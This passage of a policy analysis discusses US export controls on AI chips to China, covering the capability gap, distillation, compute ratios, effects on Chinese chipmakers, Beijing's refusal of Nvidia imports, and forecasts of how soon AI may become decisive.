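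Other estimates of the total effect are close to IFP's. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which implies that distillation recovers nearly three to six months. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole recovers somewhat more than 6.5 months. A developer that waits a few months can also buy the same training datasets and RL practice tasks far more cheaply, and hear about successful research techniques. Some followers may steal secrets or model weights.

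Knowing that something works also saves effort, even if the leader publishes few details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. American developers also benefit from copying, since they can study open Chinese models.

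Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese developers have also made innovations of their own that American researchers recognise. If some of the 6.5 months is due to better Chinese methods, stopping distillation would reopen less of the gap than IFP's estimate implies.

American developers have begun to test this by making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. ChinaTalk doubts that such measures will be enough without much tighter limits on access. Even if a coding model hides its reasoning, customers can still see its code and actions, and they can check the code by running it.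 If the measures halved what copying recovers, the conversion above would put the gap at about 9.8 months. In November 2026, Ahmed reported an estimate that the gap would be nine months if tighter defences against distillation held Chinese models back further.

### When better methods narrow the gap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has 160 units of compute, the follower has 10, and a certain capability takes 20. A new method then halves the compute that every task needs. The follower can now train a model with that capability, while the leader's 160 units can do what previously took 320. The ratio is still 16 to 1, so the conversion still gives a 13-month lead.

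Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of the fall in the compute needed for a given AI capability. More developers can reach that capability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it has (the performance effect). A government that wants only to stay ahead can tolerate the access effect, because its own developers are advancing too. But it cannot rely on chip controls to deny a rival a particular military capability indefinitely, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling. The controls can delay the rival, which gives the government time to prepare defences.

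Better methods would close the gap only if Chinese developers gained more from them than American ones. They might, because a shortage of chips pushes developers to economise. DeepSeek, for example, invented an efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text. A failed experiment also wastes less compute when training runs are smaller. But experiments still take compute, and some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. American companies also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concludes that developers with more compute are more likely to find new methods first.

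Many Chinese innovations also reach American developers, because Chinese companies often publish their methods along with their models. A Chinese developer could keep a major advance secret to benefit more from it, but would give up some of the attention and users that open releases bring. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

### Imported, rented and home-made chips

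China can also narrow the compute ratio itself by buying more chips legally, smuggling them in, renting time on them abroad or making its own. In the conversion above, each doubling of China's compute relative to America's takes 3.25 months off the lead, wherever the chips come from.

China has relied on foreign chips for much of its AI compute. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a much larger gap than in the compute each country has available. It expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Without those chips, China would have a third as much compute, which converts to about five months of extra lead for the United States. That is nearly as much as IFP estimates distillation recovers.

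A single enforcement failure can let through a lot of computing power. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim says that TSMC breached the controls by making about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei through a proxy company. Together they provided as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100s. Even the highest estimates of smuggling at the time were typically in the tens of thousands of chips.

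Renting was China's largest source of American compute before the remote-access rule of November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Tighter rules seem to have had some effect. Ahmed cites reports that Z.ai has postponed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. An operator can stop renting to a customer at short notice, whereas chips already in China may stay in use for years.

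Legal sales could change the ratio much faster. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would reduce that to 1.2 to 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a faster, less precise number format. If the two countries' total stocks of compute had these ratios, the lead from compute alone would fall from 14–18 months to 1–9 months. The lead would shrink more slowly in practice, because one year's chips are only part of the stock. The effect would also depend on whether Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips. It told them to hold off buying H200s after the United States approved sales in January.

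American export policy has less control over Chinese-made chips than over China's other sources of computing power. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, partly because China would struggle to expand its chip production quickly. It was less certain about the longer run.

### Why the route to parity matters

If Chinese models drew level with American ones, the value of the controls would depend on how Chinese developers had caught up. If they had done it by copying, then with fixed recovery the United States would still have about four times as much compute. Chip controls would still protect that advantage, and lifting them would help Chinese developers move past the frontier, which is hard to do by copying. American companies could also try to reopen a gap by restricting access to their models. *The Latest in U.S.-China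 AI Competition*, from the American think tank CFR, argued that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 suggested China was relying on copying. It said China was using every available means to stay six to eight months behind, and was becoming more reliant on American technology to do so.

Chinese developers might instead have caught up by using smuggled or rented American chips. Parity would then be a sign of weak enforcement. Existing controls would restrain China very little, but better enforcement could restore some of the American lead as older chips wore out and American developers bought newer ones. Lifting the controls would remove that possibility and make it easier for China to expand its computing power further.

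If China had caught up by making its own chips of comparable quality and in comparable volume, controls on finished chips would achieve little and would cost American companies sales. Controls on chipmaking tools could still be useful if Chinese factories depended on foreign machines or parts.

If the restricted country caught up through a breakthrough in method, the compute ratio would not change. Once American developers learned how the method worked, they could apply it with much more compute and regain the lead, so chip controls would be as valuable as before. A government that ended the controls because the models were briefly equal would give up its advantage when it was most useful.

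A test of equal performance cannot distinguish between these cases. An exit condition for chip controls would also need to account for the compute ratio and how much of China's compute comes from chips it could replace without imports.

### What compute is worth when the models are equal

In the same RAND commentary, Heim argues that the United States would keep a large advantage even if Chinese models were just as good. American companies use a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train a few. Having less compute limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. Heim compares copies of a model to virtual employees and expects the country that can run more of them to gain a growing economic advantage.

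The text of RAND's commentary puts the American compute advantage at roughly ten to one, but its chart shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4 to one. Either ratio would be a large advantage. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. They did not on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about total compute doesn't depend on that forecast.

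Chinese companies' trouble serving customers supports Heim's case. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot acknowledged users' complaints that Kimi K2 was very slow soon after releasing the model in July 2025. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek has admitted it cannot serve V4 Pro to most customers because it lacks the chips.

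Foreign companies can run openly released Chinese models on their own chips, which gets around part of this problem. Open releases spread the models abroad but do not give China more compute for its own research or armed forces. Distillation can help at home by making smaller models that need less compute to run. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that Chinese industry now widely uses distillation for this purpose. American companies can distill their models too, so the method saves compute on both sides.

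Heim's argument is strongest for uses that need many copies of a model, such as automating office work across an economy. It is weaker if a government mainly fears one dangerous use that needs only a few copies, because a small team with one very capable hacking model might do serious damage without a large national stock of chips.

Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by CSIS, challenges the focus on national totals by arguing that China needs only enough compute in one place for one developer to match the best American models. The paper projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips. Harithas thought China could match that number and possibly keep up as training clusters grew to between 300,000 and a million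 chips.

The lower quality of Chinese chips makes this harder, but not impossible at first. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, about 7 percent of the stock that CSIS projected for China. Matching a million B200s would take 3 million 910Cs, or about 65 percent of that stock. Harithas accepts that the strategy would fail in the long run if a single frontier model needed millions of chips, as some experts expect by 2030. The controls would then become more effective as training runs grew, unless China's chip stock grew just as fast.

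Matching the compute used for one training run is also easier than matching a developer's total compute, because most of that total goes to experiments. But concentrating a country's compute in one developer can help with experiments too. Suppose the national ratio is 10 to 1 and the largest developer in each country has a fifth of its country's compute. The ratio between the two developers is then also 10 to 1, which converts to a lead of 10.8 months. If China gave half of its compute to one developer, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1 and the lead to 6.5 months. Copying could then close most or all of the remaining lead, even though the United States as a whole would still have ten times as much compute.

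Concentrating compute in this way would leave less for China's other developers and for everyday use, and the United States could respond by concentrating its own. Even so, Heim and Harithas can both be right, because one Chinese developer could reach the frontier while the rest of China's economy remained short of AI.

A government worried about a single powerful system would therefore need to know how much compute the largest Chinese developer controls, as well as the national ratio. That may be difficult. CSIS expects China to conceal its largest clusters, and suggests the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one to two years after they happen.

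## How controls affect the restricted country's chip industry

Export controls keep foreign chips out of China, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to make more of their own. If this second effect is strong enough, each year of controls brings China closer to chip parity, at which point withholding finished chips achieves little. How quickly that happens depends on how much the controls speed up China's chip industry and how much they hold it back. It also matters whether the United States could undo any speedup by selling chips again.

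### How denial helps Chinese chipmakers

Before the controls, Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy Chinese chips, because Nvidia's were faster and came with software that engineers already knew. After the controls cut off access to Nvidia's best products, some of those developers turned to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which could not have won their business in open competition.

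Export controls can make research more profitable for the restricted country's chipmakers by bringing them more customers. Suppose a chipmaker could spend $1 billion on a better design and would earn $5,000 on each chip it sold. If it expects to sell 50,000 chips, the design would bring in $250 million and wouldn't be worth developing. If the controls raise expected sales to 500,000, the same design would bring in $2.5 billion. Customers also find faults and adapt their software to the chips, which makes the next version easier to sell.

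The controls also strengthen the case for state support, because officials can no longer count on imports. In May 2024, China launched its third national semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* by the pseudonymous blogger Jordamøn (2026). Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* cites a CSIS assessment that China increased state-backed investment after every tightening of the controls.

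China would probably have spent much of this money without the controls. FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours the controls, points out that Xi Jinping's drive for technological self-reliance predates them. According to Just Security, Chris Miller of Tufts University estimates that China has invested as much as the US CHIPS Act in almost every year since 2014. That act allocated about $52.7 billion, so the 2024 fund is smaller than one year of the spending he describes.

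The controls' effect on customers is easier to see. The Chinese state funded chip factories for years, but Chinese AI developers did not give up Nvidia. By 2025, under the controls, Chinese makers had 41 percent of the market.

### What Chinese chipmakers lose

The controls also slow China's chip industry by cutting off tools, components and knowledge. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese-made chips, while controls on tools limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. A government can therefore apply either kind of control without the other.

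Knowledge is harder to track than tools, but companies learn from the products they import. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, built a model of world trade in which a country's technology improves through its own research and through knowledge from its trading partners. The knowledge that arrives from each partner depends on how much the country buys from it:

knowledge received = constant × partner's research output × (partner's share of purchases)^ν

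The economists estimated the exponent ν by comparing trade flows with patent citations, which show whose inventions a new patent builds on. Shared knowledge can also cause trade, so they relied on changes in trade that probably had other causes, such as better aircraft. Their main estimate is 0.307, which means that halving a partner's share of purchases reduces the knowledge received by 19 percent, and cutting the share by 90 percent reduces it by 51 percent. With their alternative estimate of 0.507, the reductions are 30 and 69 percent.

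Ma and colleagues then simulated American export controls as a tax on sales to China in six industries whose products have both civilian and military uses. Chips belong to the computer and electronics industry:

| Simulated change | 30% export tax | 100% export tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese technology, computers and electronics | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Chinese research, computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.5% |
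| US technology, computers and electronics | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| US research, computers and electronics | −1.1% | −1.0% |
| China's real income | −0.39% | −0.82% |
| US real income | −0.06% | −0.05% |

Chinese companies did more research in some other industries, such as chemicals and machinery, but their technology still ended up less advanced than it would have been. The extra research offset little of the loss. If Chinese research had stayed constant, the lower tax would have cost China 0.42 percent of its income instead of 0.39 percent.

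Chinese research in computers and electronics fell as well. In the model, research follows an industry's profits, so a likely reason is that Chinese electronics makers lose sales when imported parts become more expensive and their own technology suffers. A revised version by Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) again found that the controls reduce technological progress in both countries.

### How Chinese companies responded to an earlier control

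The best direct evidence of how companies respond comes from a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's armed forces. The first draft covered 77 categories of product. After public comments, officials removed 18 of them, based on the goods' military use, the volume of American exports and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only the 18 others. They followed both groups until 2013:

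| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
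| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |

Other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost imports. The affected firms did much more research, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent.

Chinese companies that made the controlled goods themselves responded even more strongly. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, although from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per company a year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02.

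When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the increases in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. A second check on a much smaller sample left several of the patent results uncertain. The number of applications that the patent office later granted also rose, so simple copying of foreign inventions is unlikely to explain the increases in patents.

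The result for suppliers has a further weakness. The economists had data on who supplied whom only for 2014, so they assumed that the same companies had been suppliers all along. The sample would therefore include a company that won these customers after 2007 because it had innovated, but might miss one that tried and failed, which would exaggerate the effect.

The study that found more research and the one that predicts worse technology can both be right, because companies can do more research and still fall behind where imports would have put them. Liu and colleagues also compared some Chinese firms with others, so they could not detect a loss that both groups shared. They leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

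### Which findings apply to AI chips

The response of Chinese suppliers in 2007 is the strongest parallel with AI chips, because Huawei and Cambricon also make substitutes for what China can no longer buy. Huawei and Cambricon have far more to gain than most of those suppliers did, since their market is so large. But their task is also harder, because a company can apply for a patent without being able to manufacture the product, whereas an AI chipmaker needs a supply of high-bandwidth memory and a factory that can reliably print fine patterns.

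The trade model is less suited to predicting the progress of AI chips. It groups them with many ordinary products in a single computer and electronics industry, and its results describe the long run without giving dates for when China would fall behind or recover. Research in the model depends on profits, but the Chinese government can pay for chip research that isn't yet profitable. The predicted fall in research is therefore less likely to apply to AI chips than the loss of foreign knowledge is.

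*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examined actual exports to China since 2020 of 32 types of chip supply chain products. It found that the controls reduced American chip exports by 21 percent, equivalent to an export tax of 4 to 7 percent. That is far below the taxes in the trade model because the export figures combine advanced chips with ordinary ones that China can still buy. The equivalent tax on the best AI chips is much higher.

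The controls increased other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China by 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139 percent and those from Japan by 65 percent, but Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in American exports. China was therefore expanding its chip industry with foreign tools, though its factories may have stockpiled some of them in case the rules tightened. The figures also include tools for older kinds of chip, so they don't show how much advanced capacity China gained.

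How much the controls slow Chinese chipmakers therefore depends heavily on American allies. The MIT Center for International Studies makes the same point about memory chips and chipmaking equipment, which come largely from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If those countries keep selling while the United States withholds finished chips, Chinese chipmakers get a protected market and can still buy the tools to supply it.

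### The cost to American exporters

Controls can also weaken the American companies whose lead they are meant to protect. A chipmaker that sells fewer chips has less money to design new ones. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that the industry needs large sales volumes to cover its huge upfront costs, and that foreign customers may avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), studied the controls that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American firms became less likely to sell the controlled goods to Russia. They also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. Basker and Kamal also found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so these costs may now affect more trade.

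Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found that controls on sales to particular Chinese customers cost American suppliers $130 billion in market value and reduced their profits, employment and bank loans.

Heavy American spending on AI infrastructure has probably offset much of the damage to AI chipmakers. When a chipmaker can sell everything it produces, losing the Chinese market costs it less than the Russian case suggests. That cost would rise if the American spending boom ended.

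The trade model also suggests that exports are a poor way to pay for research if the government can subsidise production at home. When Ma and colleagues assumed the United States maximised only its own income, its best policy was to subsidise computer and electronics exports to China by 65 percent. When they also let it subsidise domestic production, the best export subsidy in that industry fell to 0.1 percent. Lost revenue is therefore a weaker argument for selling chips to China if the government is willing to support American chipmakers directly.

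### When strict controls backfire

The 2024 article *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses Stackelberg models, games in which one side moves first and the other responds, to show how the United States can impose hard choices on China. The American advantage in such a game can shrink as China responds, so a policy that works well at first may work badly later.

A simple example shows how the time horizon matters. Suppose a country imports chips with 80 units of computing power a year and makes another 20 units itself. If imports continue, its own output grows by 20 percent a year. If they stop, the country loses 80 units a year at once, but its chipmakers may grow faster. The table shows how long it would take for the country to be better supplied than if imports had continued:

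| Yearly growth of home output without imports | Yearly supply is higher after | Total supply since the cut-off is higher after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no boost) | Never | Never |
| 30% | 9 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 7 years |

This example uses invented numbers and ignores that real chips wear out and improve, but it illustrates how a control can work for several years and still backfire later. Tool controls delay the backfire. In this example, if growth is held to 30 percent instead of 50 percent, yearly supply takes four more years to overtake.

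ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, also links the dispute over chip controls to how soon people expect AI to transform the world. People who expect this within two to three years, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have reason to accept controls that later strengthen China's chip industry in return for an advantage now. For someone who expects the same change in 15 years, a stronger Chinese chip industry is a much more serious problem. A lenient policy carries the opposite risk of giving China more compute during the years that may matter most.

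### How China responded when chips were on offer again

In 2025 and 2026, the United States again allowed some chip sales to China, but Beijing no longer wanted them. Nvidia had sold hundreds of thousands of H20 chips to Chinese customers, earning $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. In April, the United States stopped the sales, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion.

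The US government said in July that it would license Nvidia's H20 chip again, and in August it approved exports in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The Diplomat's *Is It Too Late for the US to Change Its Chip Strategy* (2025) reports that the American aim by then was to keep China dependent on US technology. But Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

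The H200 was a much better chip, but the result was similar. American officials licensed nearly 900,000 chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. If all were H200s, they would have the processing power of about 1.2 million Huawei 910Cs. Brookings says ten Chinese companies had approval to buy H200s but had bought none by mid-May.

Beijing was responsible for this, not Chinese companies, which had reportedly ordered more than twice as many chips as the United States licensed. In January 2026, according to Jordamøn, Chinese customs officers were told to block imports of the chip, and the government told companies to buy Nvidia products only for their operations abroad. The American licences required the chips to stay in China, so a company could not buy them and satisfy both governments.

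Chinese officials were also pushing buyers towards domestic chips. Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba placed bulk orders for Huawei's Ascend chips, which pushed prices up by about 20 percent. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

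Brookings thinks the H20 episode taught Chinese officials that Washington could withdraw the H200 just as suddenly. Brookings also suggests that the officials are accepting weaker AI models now in return for a stronger chip industry later. China made a similar choice with payment cards, keeping out Visa and Mastercard while its domestic network, UnionPay, developed. It lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026.

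### Why renewed sales do not reverse the investment

Even if Beijing let the chips in, most of what Chinese companies have built would remain. A company builds a factory only if it expects to recover the full cost, but once the factory is built, the company will keep producing as long as the price covers the cost of running it.

Suppose a Chinese AI chip costs $10,000 to make, of which $6,000 pays for the factory and the design and $4,000 for materials, power and labour. An equally good import at $9,000 would deter a company from investing in the factory and design. Once the company has invested, only an import below $4,000 would make it stop production. Imports priced between $4,000 and $9,000 could therefore have prevented the industry from growing, but can no longer shut it down.

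Customers have sunk costs too. A developer that has rewritten its software for Ascend chips would have to pay to switch back, and its engineers now know the Chinese system. State support makes a reversal even less likely, because the government can cover losses that would otherwise force a chipmaker to close.

Some historical evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues cite research by the economist Réka Juhász on the blockade that cut France off from British goods during the Napoleonic Wars. French producers took up mechanised cotton spinning while the blockade protected them, and the effects on French industry lasted. The 2007 rule can't be used to test whether effects last after a restriction ends, because it remained in force throughout the period Liu and colleagues studied.

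Late sales could therefore leave a country with more compute than if trade had never stopped. In the earlier example with 50 percent growth, home output reaches about 152 units after five years. If the country then resumes importing 80 units a year and keeps its own factories running, it has 232 units a year, compared with 130 if imports had continued.

Renewed sales could still slow the industry's growth. Chipmakers need new factories and designs every few years, and they may invest less if they expect Nvidia to take their customers. This is the most plausible way for exports to limit domestic substitution, but it affects only future investment.

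### Whether sales keep China dependent

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales will keep Chinese companies on American hardware and software, leaving less business for Huawei. The argument has some merit, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it for chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large purchases of H200s could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and make developers less willing to adapt their software to them.

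But Chinese officials can see this too, which gives them a reason to refuse the chips. A policy of keeping China dependent works only if Beijing permits the dependence, and in 2026 it largely did not, at least inside China.

Sales would also have to replace Chinese chips instead of adding to them. Chips are so scarce in China that a developer can buy every Ascend that Huawei can deliver and still want H200s, so American exports give China more compute without taking many customers from Huawei. That would change only if supply caught up with demand, or if buyers cancelled orders for Chinese chips because they preferred Nvidia's.

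*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that China is trying to use American chips in the short term while it builds its own industry. Relaxing the controls makes both easier. China's rule allowing companies to buy Nvidia products for use abroad fits this description, since it gave them access to good chips while keeping the home market for Chinese ones.

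That also casts doubt on Brookings' claim that Chinese AI companies do not need American chips. Nvidia may have lost its sales inside China, but Chinese developers were still renting large amounts of American computing power elsewhere while Beijing was turning away imports. Selling chips to China is therefore not the only thing that keeps them dependent on American computing power.

China's dependence is also useful to Washington only if Washington can threaten to cut off supply, and that threat gives China a reason to find substitutes. Perry World House argues that pausing the controls would not remove this reason, because Chinese officials know the United States could restrict chips again at any time. It therefore expects strict controls to add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency now, while still slowing China's AI development.

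## Controls with no end date, or early removal

The two simplest policies need no exit condition. A government can keep its controls for as long as they seem useful, or it can drop them soon and rely on its companies to stay ahead. Which is better depends mainly on whether China reaches chip parity before or after AI becomes decisive, meaning capable enough that the country with the better AI could gain a lasting military or economic advantage. The controls could determine who gains that advantage only until China reaches parity.

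### The case for keeping controls

The best-known version of this case is Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025. Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips, which several American companies would have. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, but Amodei doubted that they would stay balanced, because China has a larger industrial base and could put more talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He said it was unclear how long this would last, but because AI can help build better AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

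Amodei wrote just after DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. He replied that developers spend any savings on training smarter models, so cheaper training does not reduce their demand for chips. He also argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. That was too optimistic about enforcement, since TSMC's breach of the controls alone gave Huawei as much computing power as about a million H100s, and Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate that smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's AI compute.

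Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the argument with two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops most smuggling, offshore renting and distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. In the second, the United States lets these continue or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces.

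Anthropic wants the larger lead partly for safety. It argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei has since added that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they are ahead. On this view, a lead is worth having even if nobody uses it for dominance, because it leaves time to make AI safe. Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in controls that hold them back.

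Another argument for permanent controls comes from trade history. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, by the US think tank American Compass, says that China lets foreign companies into its market only until local ones have learned enough to replace them, and cites solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications. If so, any sales Nvidia regained in China would be temporary. American Compass wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

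### The case for removing them early

The main argument for early removal is that American chipmakers need Chinese sales to pay for research. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, argues that the American market alone is too small to fund this research. Sales to China would also leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers.

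ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* proposes banning sales to organisations that threaten national security and making other Chinese customers wait a fixed period, such as 6 or 12 months, before they can order a new chip. American customers could order first, and Nvidia would no longer need to design weaker chips for China. Under a 12-month wait, Chinese companies could already order the Blackwell chips that Nvidia was selling in 2025, so in practice the proposal would remove most of the present controls.

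Castro (2026), ITIF's president, makes a more recent version of this argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but argues that delay is not success if it ends with a stronger competitor.

The lost revenue is the weaker part of this case. ITIF was also objecting to the Diffusion Rule's limits on some 120 other countries, and those limits no longer exist. Toolmakers complained similarly of lost sales, but ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as finding that customers outside China made up for the losses within a few quarters. Removing the controls might not restore many sales either, because China was still effectively blocking H200 imports in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

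ICLE also argues that controls may make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. A war would probably destroy or disrupt TSMC's factories, and China has less to lose from that if it cannot buy their best chips anyway. The effect is probably limited as long as China still depends on Taiwan for ordinary chips, but a war would do so much damage that even a small increase in its likelihood matters.

There is also a case for tolerating indirect access. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, describes letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad as a deliberate trade-off that drew business away from Chinese chip factories and may have let American officials watch what the developers were doing. The column favors building long-term technological leadership over fully exploiting a brief advantage.

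Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) states the timing argument most directly. If superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, were close and needed the best chips, delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. But in February 2026, Brookings thought AI progress had "hit a wall" and that the controls would therefore mainly give up a large market to Chinese chipmakers. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had drawn the opposite conclusion, arguing that if superintelligence is achievable, the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them.

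Both camps want to keep the controls on chipmaking tools, so their dispute is about finished chips and rented computing power. ITIF says it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish", and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, cited by ICLE, would strengthen controls on tools and drop those on finished chips. On the other side, Chhabra (2025), who is Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that tools are the most durable source of American leverage, because China can stockpile or smuggle chips but would find the tools extremely hard to make.

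### How soon AI might become decisive

AI progress has continued since Brookings claimed it had hit a wall. Two months after that claim, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. By autumn there was also evidence that progress had sped up.

That evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

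According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up in AI progress to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. These findings support Amodei's claim that a lead in AI can help the leader get further ahead.

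The size of the speed-up is less certain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

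Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimated the gain, or much of the work that AI speeds up does not limit progress. Humans still direct the research, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

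Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were also improving rapidly, and warned that these models' capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Many forecasts now put decisive AI only a few years away. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028, and OpenAI is working towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that extending METR's trend would bring full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, in less than a year. Such extrapolations are fragile, and thezvi lists several ways this one could fail. But some recent forecasts have underestimated progress. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to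 1.3 times in 2026.

Others expect a longer wait. In early 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert told an interviewer that AI company leaders had "been saying two years for a while" and had their own incentives. He added a few years to their forecasts and arrived at 2030 or slightly later. In ICLE's slower scenario, major advances take ten years or more. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gave a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence, but also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as developers reached the limit of how much compute they could shift to reinforcement learning. METR's data from Anthropic showed no such slowdown by October 2026.

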